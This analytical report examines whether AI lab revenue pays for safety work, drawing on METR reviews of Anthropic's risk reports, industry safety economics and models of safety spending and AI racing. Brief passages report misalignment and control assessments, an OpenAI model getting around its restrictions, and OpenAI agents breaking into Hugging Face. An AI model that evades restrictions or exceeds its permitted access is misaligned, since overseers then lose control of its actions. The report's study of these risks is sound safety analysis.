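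Many employees give through donor-advised funds, accounts that bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Charities may then take more time to spend it, because they have to find researchers and projects before they can use a sudden increase in income. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

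The amounts also change with the share price. TechCrunch estimated the fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts at $156 billion, based on a price of about $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64 a share, Canelakes recalculated the total as $144 billion. About half of the staff take part in the matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share a newer employee pledges. The founders' $112 billion would be additional, but the prospectus describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money.

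Still, just one percent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, enough to pay all 373 people in Olson's count for about six years at $500,000 each. AI safety funders who already have cash could also spend it without waiting for May, because they expect more to follow. Coefficient Giving did this for global health in July 2026, when it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to charities in that field, to $1 billion, saying it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work".

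### Whether safety spending followed revenue

Individual cases suggest that different kinds of safety work had different triggers. OpenAI promised compute for long-term research, and Anthropic started preparing ASL-3, before either company had made a profit or built a model that it rated as hazardous. Both labs then finished the safeguards required for a particular launch around the time it happened. OpenAI added a monitor for its long-running model only after the model had got around its restrictions. Long-term research was promised resources earliest, but in the one case with detailed reporting it also lost out most clearly inside the company.

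These cases don't show a trend in spending. The publication count is the only measure here that covers several years at more than one lab. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025 while the safety share on its main blog was falling, but OpenAI's revenue more than tripled as its safety share rose. Given these opposite results and the count's weaknesses, it is poor evidence of a link between revenue and safety in either direction.

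A lab's safety spending can grow without safety becoming a higher priority. OpenAI's research spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. If safety had received 1% of that in both years (an invented share), the amount would have risen from $78 million to $192 million, but safety's share would not have changed. To show whether both the amount of safety research and its priority had increased, a lab would have to publish its safety staff, compute and budget for each year under one definition, and separate out the part it needed for product launches.

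### What METR's reviews found

METR has checked some of the results of Anthropic's safety spending. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Most of the others depend on safety work, such as tests for misalignment and controls that would limit the harm. Anthropic called it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe if misalignment were both hidden and pervasive.

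METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

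Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their verdict covers misalignment, so it is little evidence about the filters that stop customers from misusing a model. It also doesn't mean that the safeguards are useless, since a model too weak to cause a catastrophe doesn't test them seriously.

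The reasoning had changed little in a year. METR (2025) had judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew roughly eightfold before the review of October 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" during this period. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company had ample cash for at least the later part of that time, so the failure is hard to blame on a shortage of money.

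Limited capabilities protect people only until the next large improvement. In November, after a second review with much more access to private data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A two-year project that began in July 2026, when Anthropic had more than $100 billion available, would not produce usable results until July 2028.

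## Evidence from other industries on cash and safety

The labs' records are too short and patchy to show whether more money makes an AI company safer. Airlines, factories, nuclear plants and oil fields have much longer records, which economists have used to study whether firms become safer when they have more cash, and whether making firms put up money in advance reduces harm. More cash usually helps a little, mostly at firms that are short of it, but a boom in sales can make a workplace more dangerous. The evidence for requiring money in advance is stronger, although it comes largely from one Texas rule for oil and gas producers.

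### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. A crash can reduce profit in the year it happens, so a same-year comparison could have made low profits look like the cause of accidents when they were the result. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time in technology and regulation.

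An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had a 7.4% lower accident rate the next year. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level. The estimate was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, which also addresses the objection that good managers may both make money and prevent accidents.

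The effect seems to come from the smaller airlines. For them, the same rise in margin was associated with an accident rate roughly 15% to 20% lower, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare for the difference between the groups to be certain, so Rose also looked at less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines but slightly more at large ones, though airlines may differ in how fully they report incidents. To explain the difference, Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, may leave them less freedom to cut back.

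A later study by Madsen complicates the result. It covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, where Madsen works. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Airlines may therefore be least safe when they are just short of a target, because a small saving on maintenance or training could be enough to reach it. Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Injury rates were higher at firms that barely met analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. As a listed company, Anthropic now faces such forecasts every quarter.

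The difference by size probably carries over to AI. One more profitable quarter might decide whether a lab as small as MiniMax was in 2024 can afford a safety test, but is unlikely to for a lab with as much cash as Anthropic. Most other conditions are different. The airlines Rose studied had close to a thousand accidents, of kinds that investigators already understood, and even the worst crash has a limited number of victims. Frontier labs have disclosed only a handful of serious incidents, and no agency inspects them as closely as the FAA inspects airlines.

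### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used a much larger sample, matching 2002 to 2009 government injury records for 25,380 US workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. They expected a company short of money to cut safety spending early, because the benefits of training, maintenance and supervision arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

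When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), its workplace injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. The rate of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this is larger than the estimated effect of a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

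The results for cash itself were weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. So they looked for events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar ones. The table gives the change in injuries they observed, calculated from their published coefficients, and the effect they inferred for a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow.

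| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Observed change in injuries | Scaled to a one-standard-deviation change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with profits abroad gained | About 2% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Companies with debts falling due lost | About 3% more | 11.9% more |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies gained when prices rose | About 3% fewer when the price rose 2.7-fold | 8.4% fewer |

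Cohn and Wardlaw describe the scaled figures in their introduction as percentage points, but the figures are percentages of the average injury rate. Only about 4% of workers were injured each year, so a fall of 8 percentage points would be impossible. The crisis figure of 11.9% looks too high. The coefficient they quote for it gives about 9%, and 11.9% would require the larger coefficient from one of their appendix tables.

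Each event has a weakness. Even before the credit crisis, the workplaces it hit differed from the comparison group, and their injury rates were moving differently. The oil test covers only 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a single hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three events. This is reasonable, though they don't call the proof conclusive. They also cite an older study by Filer and Golbe, in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study had a small sample, and a firm can cut safety in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

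*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports the result for debt. It examined firms that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a firm operates, and found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces more dangerous.

An AI lab's fixed commitments, such as Anthropic's computing contracts, are similar to debt. The benefits of a lab's long-term safety research are slow to appear and hard to show to investors, which Cohn and Wardlaw think makes safety spending easy to cut. Ordinary companies, like AI labs, don't generally track what they spend on safety.

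But the injuries in this study were mostly falls, strains and cuts. A factory manager sees several a year and can tell whether a new procedure works. The employer also bears much of the cost through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and insurance. Cohn and Wardlaw put that cost very roughly at $99,000 per injury. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients, rather than the lab, suffer most of the harm.

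### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Nuclear power is closer to AI in one respect, because its worst possible accident is far worse than the accidents that usually happen. Starting in the late 1990s, US utilities sold or spun off about half of the country's nuclear plants. Regulators had set the old owners' prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to save money.

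Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear plants that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. She looked at fires, unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. None of these measures got worse, and her abstract concludes that safety improved. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) is a little more cautious, because the events are rare and the estimates noisy. The plants also produced more electricity after the sales, so any safety gains did not come from running them less.

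The improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to the points they raised. Neither side found that the sales made plants less safe, so the most cautious reading is that safety did not measurably fall.

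Hausman's result conflicts less directly with the airline and workplace studies than it seems to. She studied what happens when an owner cares more about profit, whereas Rose, like Cohn and Wardlaw, studied what happens when a firm has less money. Hausman's plants had plenty of money, since a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built. BP was also one of the world's richest companies in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve that BP could easily have afforded to replace.

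A nuclear owner has a strong commercial reason to make such repairs, because an unsafe plant stops earning. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. It makes $720,000 a day, so a 30-day shutdown costs $21.6 million. A repair that cuts the yearly chance of such a shutdown from 10% to 5% is worth about $1.1 million a year to the owner, even if the owner cares nothing about the public. An owner who can pass costs on to customers has less reason to hurry.

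Hausman says her explanation relies on a strong regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. She adds that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect. Wolak and Taylor credit part of the nuclear industry's success to its own non-profit body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which monitors plants and gives their owners strong incentives to reduce risk.

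For AI, the link between an accident and lost revenue is much weaker. Anthropic temporarily lost sales when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But OpenAI's sales kept growing fast in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers were buying other models, and the failure of an internal test did not make those any less useful. A lab could also keep earning money from a model after it was stolen.

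Hausman also couldn't measure whether the sales changed the risk of a meltdown, because no US plant had one in those years. She had to assume that the risk of a catastrophe rises and falls with the rate of small failures. Engineers have decades of evidence about how a small fault in a reactor can grow into a large one, but AI researchers have very little evidence of this kind about models.

### When more revenue makes work more dangerous

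Mining gives the most useful test of how revenue, as opposed to cash, affects safety. Metal prices move on world markets for reasons unrelated to safety at a particular mine. A price rise brings a mine more cash, which it could spend on safety. It also makes each hour of production more valuable, so stopping to train workers or repair a machine costs more.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and violations of safety rules in US metal mines rose substantially when prices rose. Higher prices gave mines more cash but also more pressure to produce, and the pressure had the stronger effect. When an event gave mines more cash without changing the value of what they produced, injuries fell.

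That helps explain why Cohn and Wardlaw found a benefit from cash. In two of their three tests, the money had little to do with demand for what the workplace produced. A tax holiday does not give a factory more orders, and a chemical plant owned by an oil company does not have to work faster when its parent earns more from oil. Airline margins probably mix the two effects, since an airline can become more profitable by filling more seats or by paying less for fuel.

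AI revenue looks more like a rise in metal prices than a tax holiday, because a lab with fast-growing sales can afford more safety researchers but also loses more money for each month it delays a model. A small lab with a model nobody wants loses almost nothing by delaying it. Testing also uses chips and engineers that a lab could use to serve customers, just as maintenance takes a mine's machines out of production.

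Grants, or profits from a parent company's unrelated business, are closer to the cash-only case. Investor capital falls in between, because it arrives before the sales but investors usually want it to produce them. So the airline and workplace results, combined with the labs' revenue growth, aren't enough to show that the labs are becoming safer.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

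A firm may skip precautions because it can't afford them, but also because it has too little to lose. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a dangerous gamble can be worth taking for a firm if the possible damages exceed its assets and bankruptcy would cancel the rest. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) was one of the early papers on it.

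Suppose a company has $1 million of assets and a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cause $50 million of harm. Safety equipment costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $500,000 of harm a year. That is well over the cost of the equipment, but the company will not buy it, because the company can lose no more than its $1 million and would therefore save only $10,000 a year on average.

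Financial assurance is money, insurance or a bond that a firm must put up before a hazardous activity begins. If the law makes this company insure itself for the full $50 million, a fair premium is $1 million a year without the equipment and $500,000 with it. Since the equipment costs $200,000 a year, buying it would save the company $300,000 a year. If the company can't afford the $700,000 a year for premium and equipment, it has to close, which is the right result if the business is worth less than the risk it creates. The scheme works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has installed the equipment and can estimate how much it reduces the risk.

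Wealthy AI labs don't have this problem with ordinary harms. Anthropic, for example, could pay a claim of several billion dollars. But a small developer of open-weight models may have few assets to lose, and no lab could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) tested what happens when a state makes oil and gas firms put up money. Wells can leak into drinking water or blow out, and an owner has to plug a well with cement when it stops producing. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the public pays.

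Many Texas producers were tiny. Boomhower's online appendix shows that four-fifths had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000, in 2010 dollars. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that Texas expected to pay $303 million to clean up 6,000 abandoned wells, or about $50,000 each. Cleaning up a single well could therefore cost more than a producer in the smallest fifth earned in a year.

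A June 2001 state law extended a partial bond requirement to every producer. A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, to pay if the producer doesn't. The insurer sets the price based on the producer's finances and safety record, so a careless firm pays more.

The way Texas introduced the rule created a natural experiment. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, had assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. So in the summer of 2002, some producers had bonds and others did not, for reasons unrelated to how they ran their wells. Boomhower could compare the two groups in the same month, at the same oil price.

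The smallest 80% of firms cut production by about 5% when they became bonded, and many left the industry. The table shows the percentage of established producers that left each year, with years starting in March.

| Size of firm | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 8.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
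| Fourth fifth | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Exits among the smallest firms were already rising in 2001, perhaps because owners knew the rule was coming. The largest firms hardly reacted. Neighbouring Louisiana had no such jump, and relative to Louisiana, the share of Texas firms leaving rose by 7.5 percentage points. The small firms that left were those with the worst environmental records, according to the American Economic Association.

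Most of their production continued under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases (rights to produce on a piece of land) changed operator while the bond requirement was taking effect, compared with 9.0% in nearby years. Larger firms with better records took over most of the output. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

Environmental damage fell after the rule. Departing firms left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by 22% to 24%. Blowouts fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison.

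The evidence on orphan wells is the most convincing, because the drop came when bonded firms began to leave. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower measures the change from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before the first producer needed a bond. Producers may have cleaned up early to get a better price from insurers, but using the earlier date also makes other causes harder to rule out. Boomhower checked the other Texas rules from those two years and found them mostly procedural. He could count blowouts only for the whole state, so he can't show that small firms caused the fall in blowouts.

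According to GDHM's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, the number of orphan wells in Texas fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, then rose to 9,715 by August 2015. The state plugs some wells with its own funds, so the bonds don't account for all of the fall. The bonds were also far too small to pay for all the clean-up. The Pulitzer Center found that they covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. Across 15 states, ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside would cover less than 2% of a projected $151.3 billion in clean-up costs. One of its examples is Remnant, a company that arrived in New Mexico's oil fields in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left 401 wells behind.

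So a bond can change which firms operate, and how carefully, even when it is too small to cover the full cost. Lawmakers can weaken it by allowing cheap substitutes. The Texas House Research Organization describes a bill that let producers with a clean record pay a non-refundable $1,000 fee instead. A flat fee raises a little money, but it gives no insurer a reason to check how a producer works.

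The Texas rule is interesting for AI because producers had to provide the guarantee before they could go on operating, whether or not they were making a profit. The rest of the arrangement is harder to copy, and the bonds and insurance proposed for AI would lack much of it. Texas has plugged thousands of wells and knows roughly what each one costs, so it can set a bond and an insurer can price it. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model that helps with cyberattacks. The Railroad Commission can also refuse to renew a licence, and a well stays where it is, whereas an AI developer can move abroad and people can copy a model's weights without limit.

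Moving production to larger firms may not make AI safer either. In Texas, large and small producers operated the same kind of well, and the large ones had better records. But the largest AI labs build the most capable models, so a rule that drove out small developers would leave the most serious hazards in place.

### Nuclear decommissioning funds

Nuclear plants have a similar problem when they close, because dismantling them is expensive and they no longer earn money from selling electricity. US owners therefore build up a separate fund while the plant is running. If a plant needs $600 million after 40 years, its owner can set aside $15 million a year, or less if the fund earns interest. The American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) lists amounts utilities have reported for such purposes, including $735 million at Entergy for decommissioning trust funds.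 The utilities use different labels, so the amounts can't be added or compared directly.

Collecting the money early avoids having to pursue an owner for it later. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes how fossil fuel companies have avoided or delayed keeping their promises to restore land once the profits had gone, leaving abandoned mines in Kentucky and unrecorded wells in Texas. A fund can still fall short if a plant closes early. In the example, closure after 20 years would leave the fund with only half the money it needs, before interest.

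A levy on sales suits costs that everyone can foresee and that arrive after decades of sales. Some AI costs are like that, such as guarding the parameters of a model that a lab no longer sells. A levy on current sales could also build a fund for safety work on later models. But it could not have paid for the two-year projects that Anthropic needed to start in 2023, when a 10% levy on its sales would have raised $4.1 million.

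## Models of when safety should be paid for

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of how much to spend on safety, and when. Under one, society should spend far more on safety each year than any lab earns from sales. The models differ on whether faster economic growth makes a society safer, and most leave out the time that safety work takes. That omission matters most for the argument that labs can wait because safety research will achieve more once stronger AI models exist.

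### When growing richer lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the risk that humanity dies out or suffers an equally permanent loss. They imagine a single planner who decides for everyone. Technology, A, grows steadily and sets the most that society could consume. The planner lets people consume a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky products or paying for protection. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

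hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety would become safer over time.

While society is poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth less than it will be later. The hazard therefore rises as technology advances. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner starts paying for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used the same idea to explain pollution.

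Wealth arrives soon enough only if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half when consumption doubles. The hazard then falls fast enough that the total risk, summed over all future years, stays finite, and society has a chance of lasting. Otherwise the hazard falls too slowly or levels off, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Macroeconomists' estimates mostly suggest that the value of an extra dollar does fall this quickly.

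In a simulation with a hazard of 0.1% a year today, the hazard keeps rising for about 25 more years and humanity's chance of survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because society spends less time at dangerous levels. These figures imply that most of the remaining risk comes while the hazard is slowly declining, and less than a tenth comes before the planner starts paying for safety.

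Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which faster growth is harmful. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that spending can't speed up, as may be true of long-term safety research, and the hazard at time t equals technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is e⁻², or 14%. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

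The danger may also come from developing new technology rather than from having it. Doubling the speed of development halves the time spent on each step. If it also doubles the yearly hazard, total risk doesn't change, and if it quadruples the yearly hazard, total risk doubles. A planner who already pays for safety can make faster development less dangerous, but this result depends partly on the assumption that one measure protects against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases fits that assumption, but securing a lab's computers doesn't, because every lab needs its own security.

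In a later version under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The weakest assumption in the 2024 version is a planner who weighs everyone's losses and always chooses the best policy. They acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth. Their formula also assumes that giving up consumption lowers the hazard in the same year. If safety work took two years, a planner who started funding it only when the hazard peaked would get no protection until two years later.

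### How much a society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given. He considers a single risk of extinction that either strikes or doesn't at the end of a set period. If s is the share of income spent on reducing it, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what people would pay for their remaining years, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying risk, effectiveness and the value of life gives 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

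Jones's main estimate is much higher. He assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This estimate gives no weight to future generations.

How much society should spend on safety depends on how much warning it has. With five years, it should spend 16.9% of GDP a year, or about 0.8 years' worth of GDP in total. With 20 years, it should spend 10.2% a year, or about 2.0 years' worth in total. The longer warning allows more total spending at a lower yearly rate, and leaves a risk of 0.62% instead of 0.78%.

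The best amount of safety spending is sometimes zero. In Jones's main case, people would pay 60% of a year's GDP to remove the part of the risk that spending can reach. He multiplies that by the number of years and by the share of this part that spending a year's GDP would remove, which gives 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3. Spending isn't worthwhile when the result is below 1, so society should spend nothing if safety spending is five times less effective than in the main case. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best amount was zero in a third of cases and averaged 8.1% of GDP.

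Effectiveness is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk of extinction from AI. Jones also treats a dollar spent in the last month of the period as being as useful as one spent in the first, so his result is little help in deciding when to spend within the decade.

Jones's work suggests that lab revenue is too small to fund the necessary safety spending. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, nearly nine times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Jones is roughly right, most of the money would have to come from governments or the wider economy.

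Bostrom (2026) asks when to build superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because these people will otherwise die of other causes. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. During that pause, a lab would pay for safety work while its new model earned little or nothing, so the money would have to come from investors or older products.

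### A spending schedule for donors

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models one funder who controls all the money donors have set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The funder can invest the money, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over AI developers.

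Their main equations, with their own estimates for research, are

change in money = investment return − spending

change in research = (yearly research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − difficulty)))

Preparedness combines research and influence. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps most near the middle. The parameter l sets how steep the curve is. The funder weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives that year.

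The exponent of 0.3 makes rushing very expensive, because doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research that year. Spreading $100 million evenly over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it all in one year, ignoring any research that goes out of date. If a lab's safety budget grew fifteenfold along with its revenue, its yearly research would little more than double.

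The table shows roughly what percentage of its money Cook and Corlouer recommend the funder spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The AGI dates are medians, so AGI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

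Donors were then spending at most 3% a year. If AGI arrives early, fast spending is better however hard the problem is. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder should save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

Cook and Corlouer expected donors' money to grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. Slower growth lowered the best spending rate, but that rate was still higher than what donors were spending. The best rate rose when they assumed that returns to spending diminish less sharply. They also considered a six-month warning shortly before AGI arrives. If the funder could spend a tenth of its money during the warning, the chance of success improved by 36%. The possibility of a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand.

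They did not anticipate the risk that money saved for later could be lost. They counted $32.3 billion among donors interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and $17 billion of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness to be its poor treatment of research that other people pay for. They also keep returns to spending constant over time, so their main results don't account for the possibility that research becomes more productive as AI improves. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which recommended spending never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI arrives soon.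 Its author doesn't think that model is correct either.

### What competition does to safety

Labs don't have a single planner or funder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.1, so a team with a capability of 0.4 can beat it by choosing any safety level below 0.3. Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety, and the danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them.

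The weak point is the assumption that safety always slows a team down, because some safety work helps a lab compete. Anthropic, for example, would not have put Fable 5 on general sale without its filters.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous possible disaster would not slow such a race, because the loser suffers from it as much as the winner. In simplified form, the two payoffs are

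going first = prize − cost − shared loss

coming second = second prize − shared loss

The shared loss is the same in both lines, so it does not affect which payoff is larger. Suppose the prize is 60, the cost is 10, the second prize is zero and the expected shared loss is 80. Going first gives −30 and coming second gives −80, so both players race even though they expect a net loss. If the shared loss is 800, the payoffs are −750 and −800, and going first is still better by 50. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In such a race, earlier revenue would not necessarily increase spending on safety, because a lab could gain more by spending it on speed.

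This result depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't change the chance of disaster. If one player's restraint gives the other time to be careful, waiting is better whenever it lowers the expected loss by more than 50. The reduction must exceed 62.5% if the loss starts at 80, but only 6.25% if it starts at 800. So a larger disaster does discourage racing if restraint reduces the risk at all.

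Tan also assumes that the player who comes second gets almost nothing. That may be true of AGI but not of today's market, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have large sales. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can agree to hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says the results differ because their players choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already in it.

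Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, looks at ordinary accidents, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. An AI provider pays for safety training, then negotiates fees with competing companies that use its model. Those companies can add safety training of their own. Each company's cost of producing one unit is

cost = a + b ÷ (safety training data)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b sets how much accidents add. If β is 0.5, a company needs four times as much data to halve the accident cost.

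Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. The provider pays for safety before it negotiates fees, which weakens its bargaining position. Suppose safety training costs the provider $10 million and saves its customers $15 million. If the provider can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it gets $7.5 million and won't do the training, even though the industry would gain $5 million overall.

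Competition among the provider's customers, however, generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. In Tan's race, by contrast, a careful player suffers the same disaster as a careless one. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so his results support the idea that sales can pay for reliability and content filters, but don't show that sales would pay for research on catastrophes, which customers have much less reason to buy.

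### Whether late money achieves more

Late revenue would be less of a problem if safety research became much more productive on capable models. One reason to expect this is that researchers would know better what to study. The philosopher Toby Ord compares looking far ahead to being nearsighted, since people working on a distant threat may pick the wrong part of the problem. OpenAI, for instance, wrote its new tests for the long-running model only after seeing how that model got around restrictions.

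Research is also taking less engineering time. A blog post from around New Year 2025, *You should delay engineering heavy research*, suggests assuming that the coding time for a project halves every year. It says researchers should explain why they need to do a project now, when in two years it would take a quarter of the engineering time. The author judged that half the papers he had worked on in 2024 were badly timed. He makes an exception for work that aims to influence policy or start new research agendas, because ideas take time to spread.

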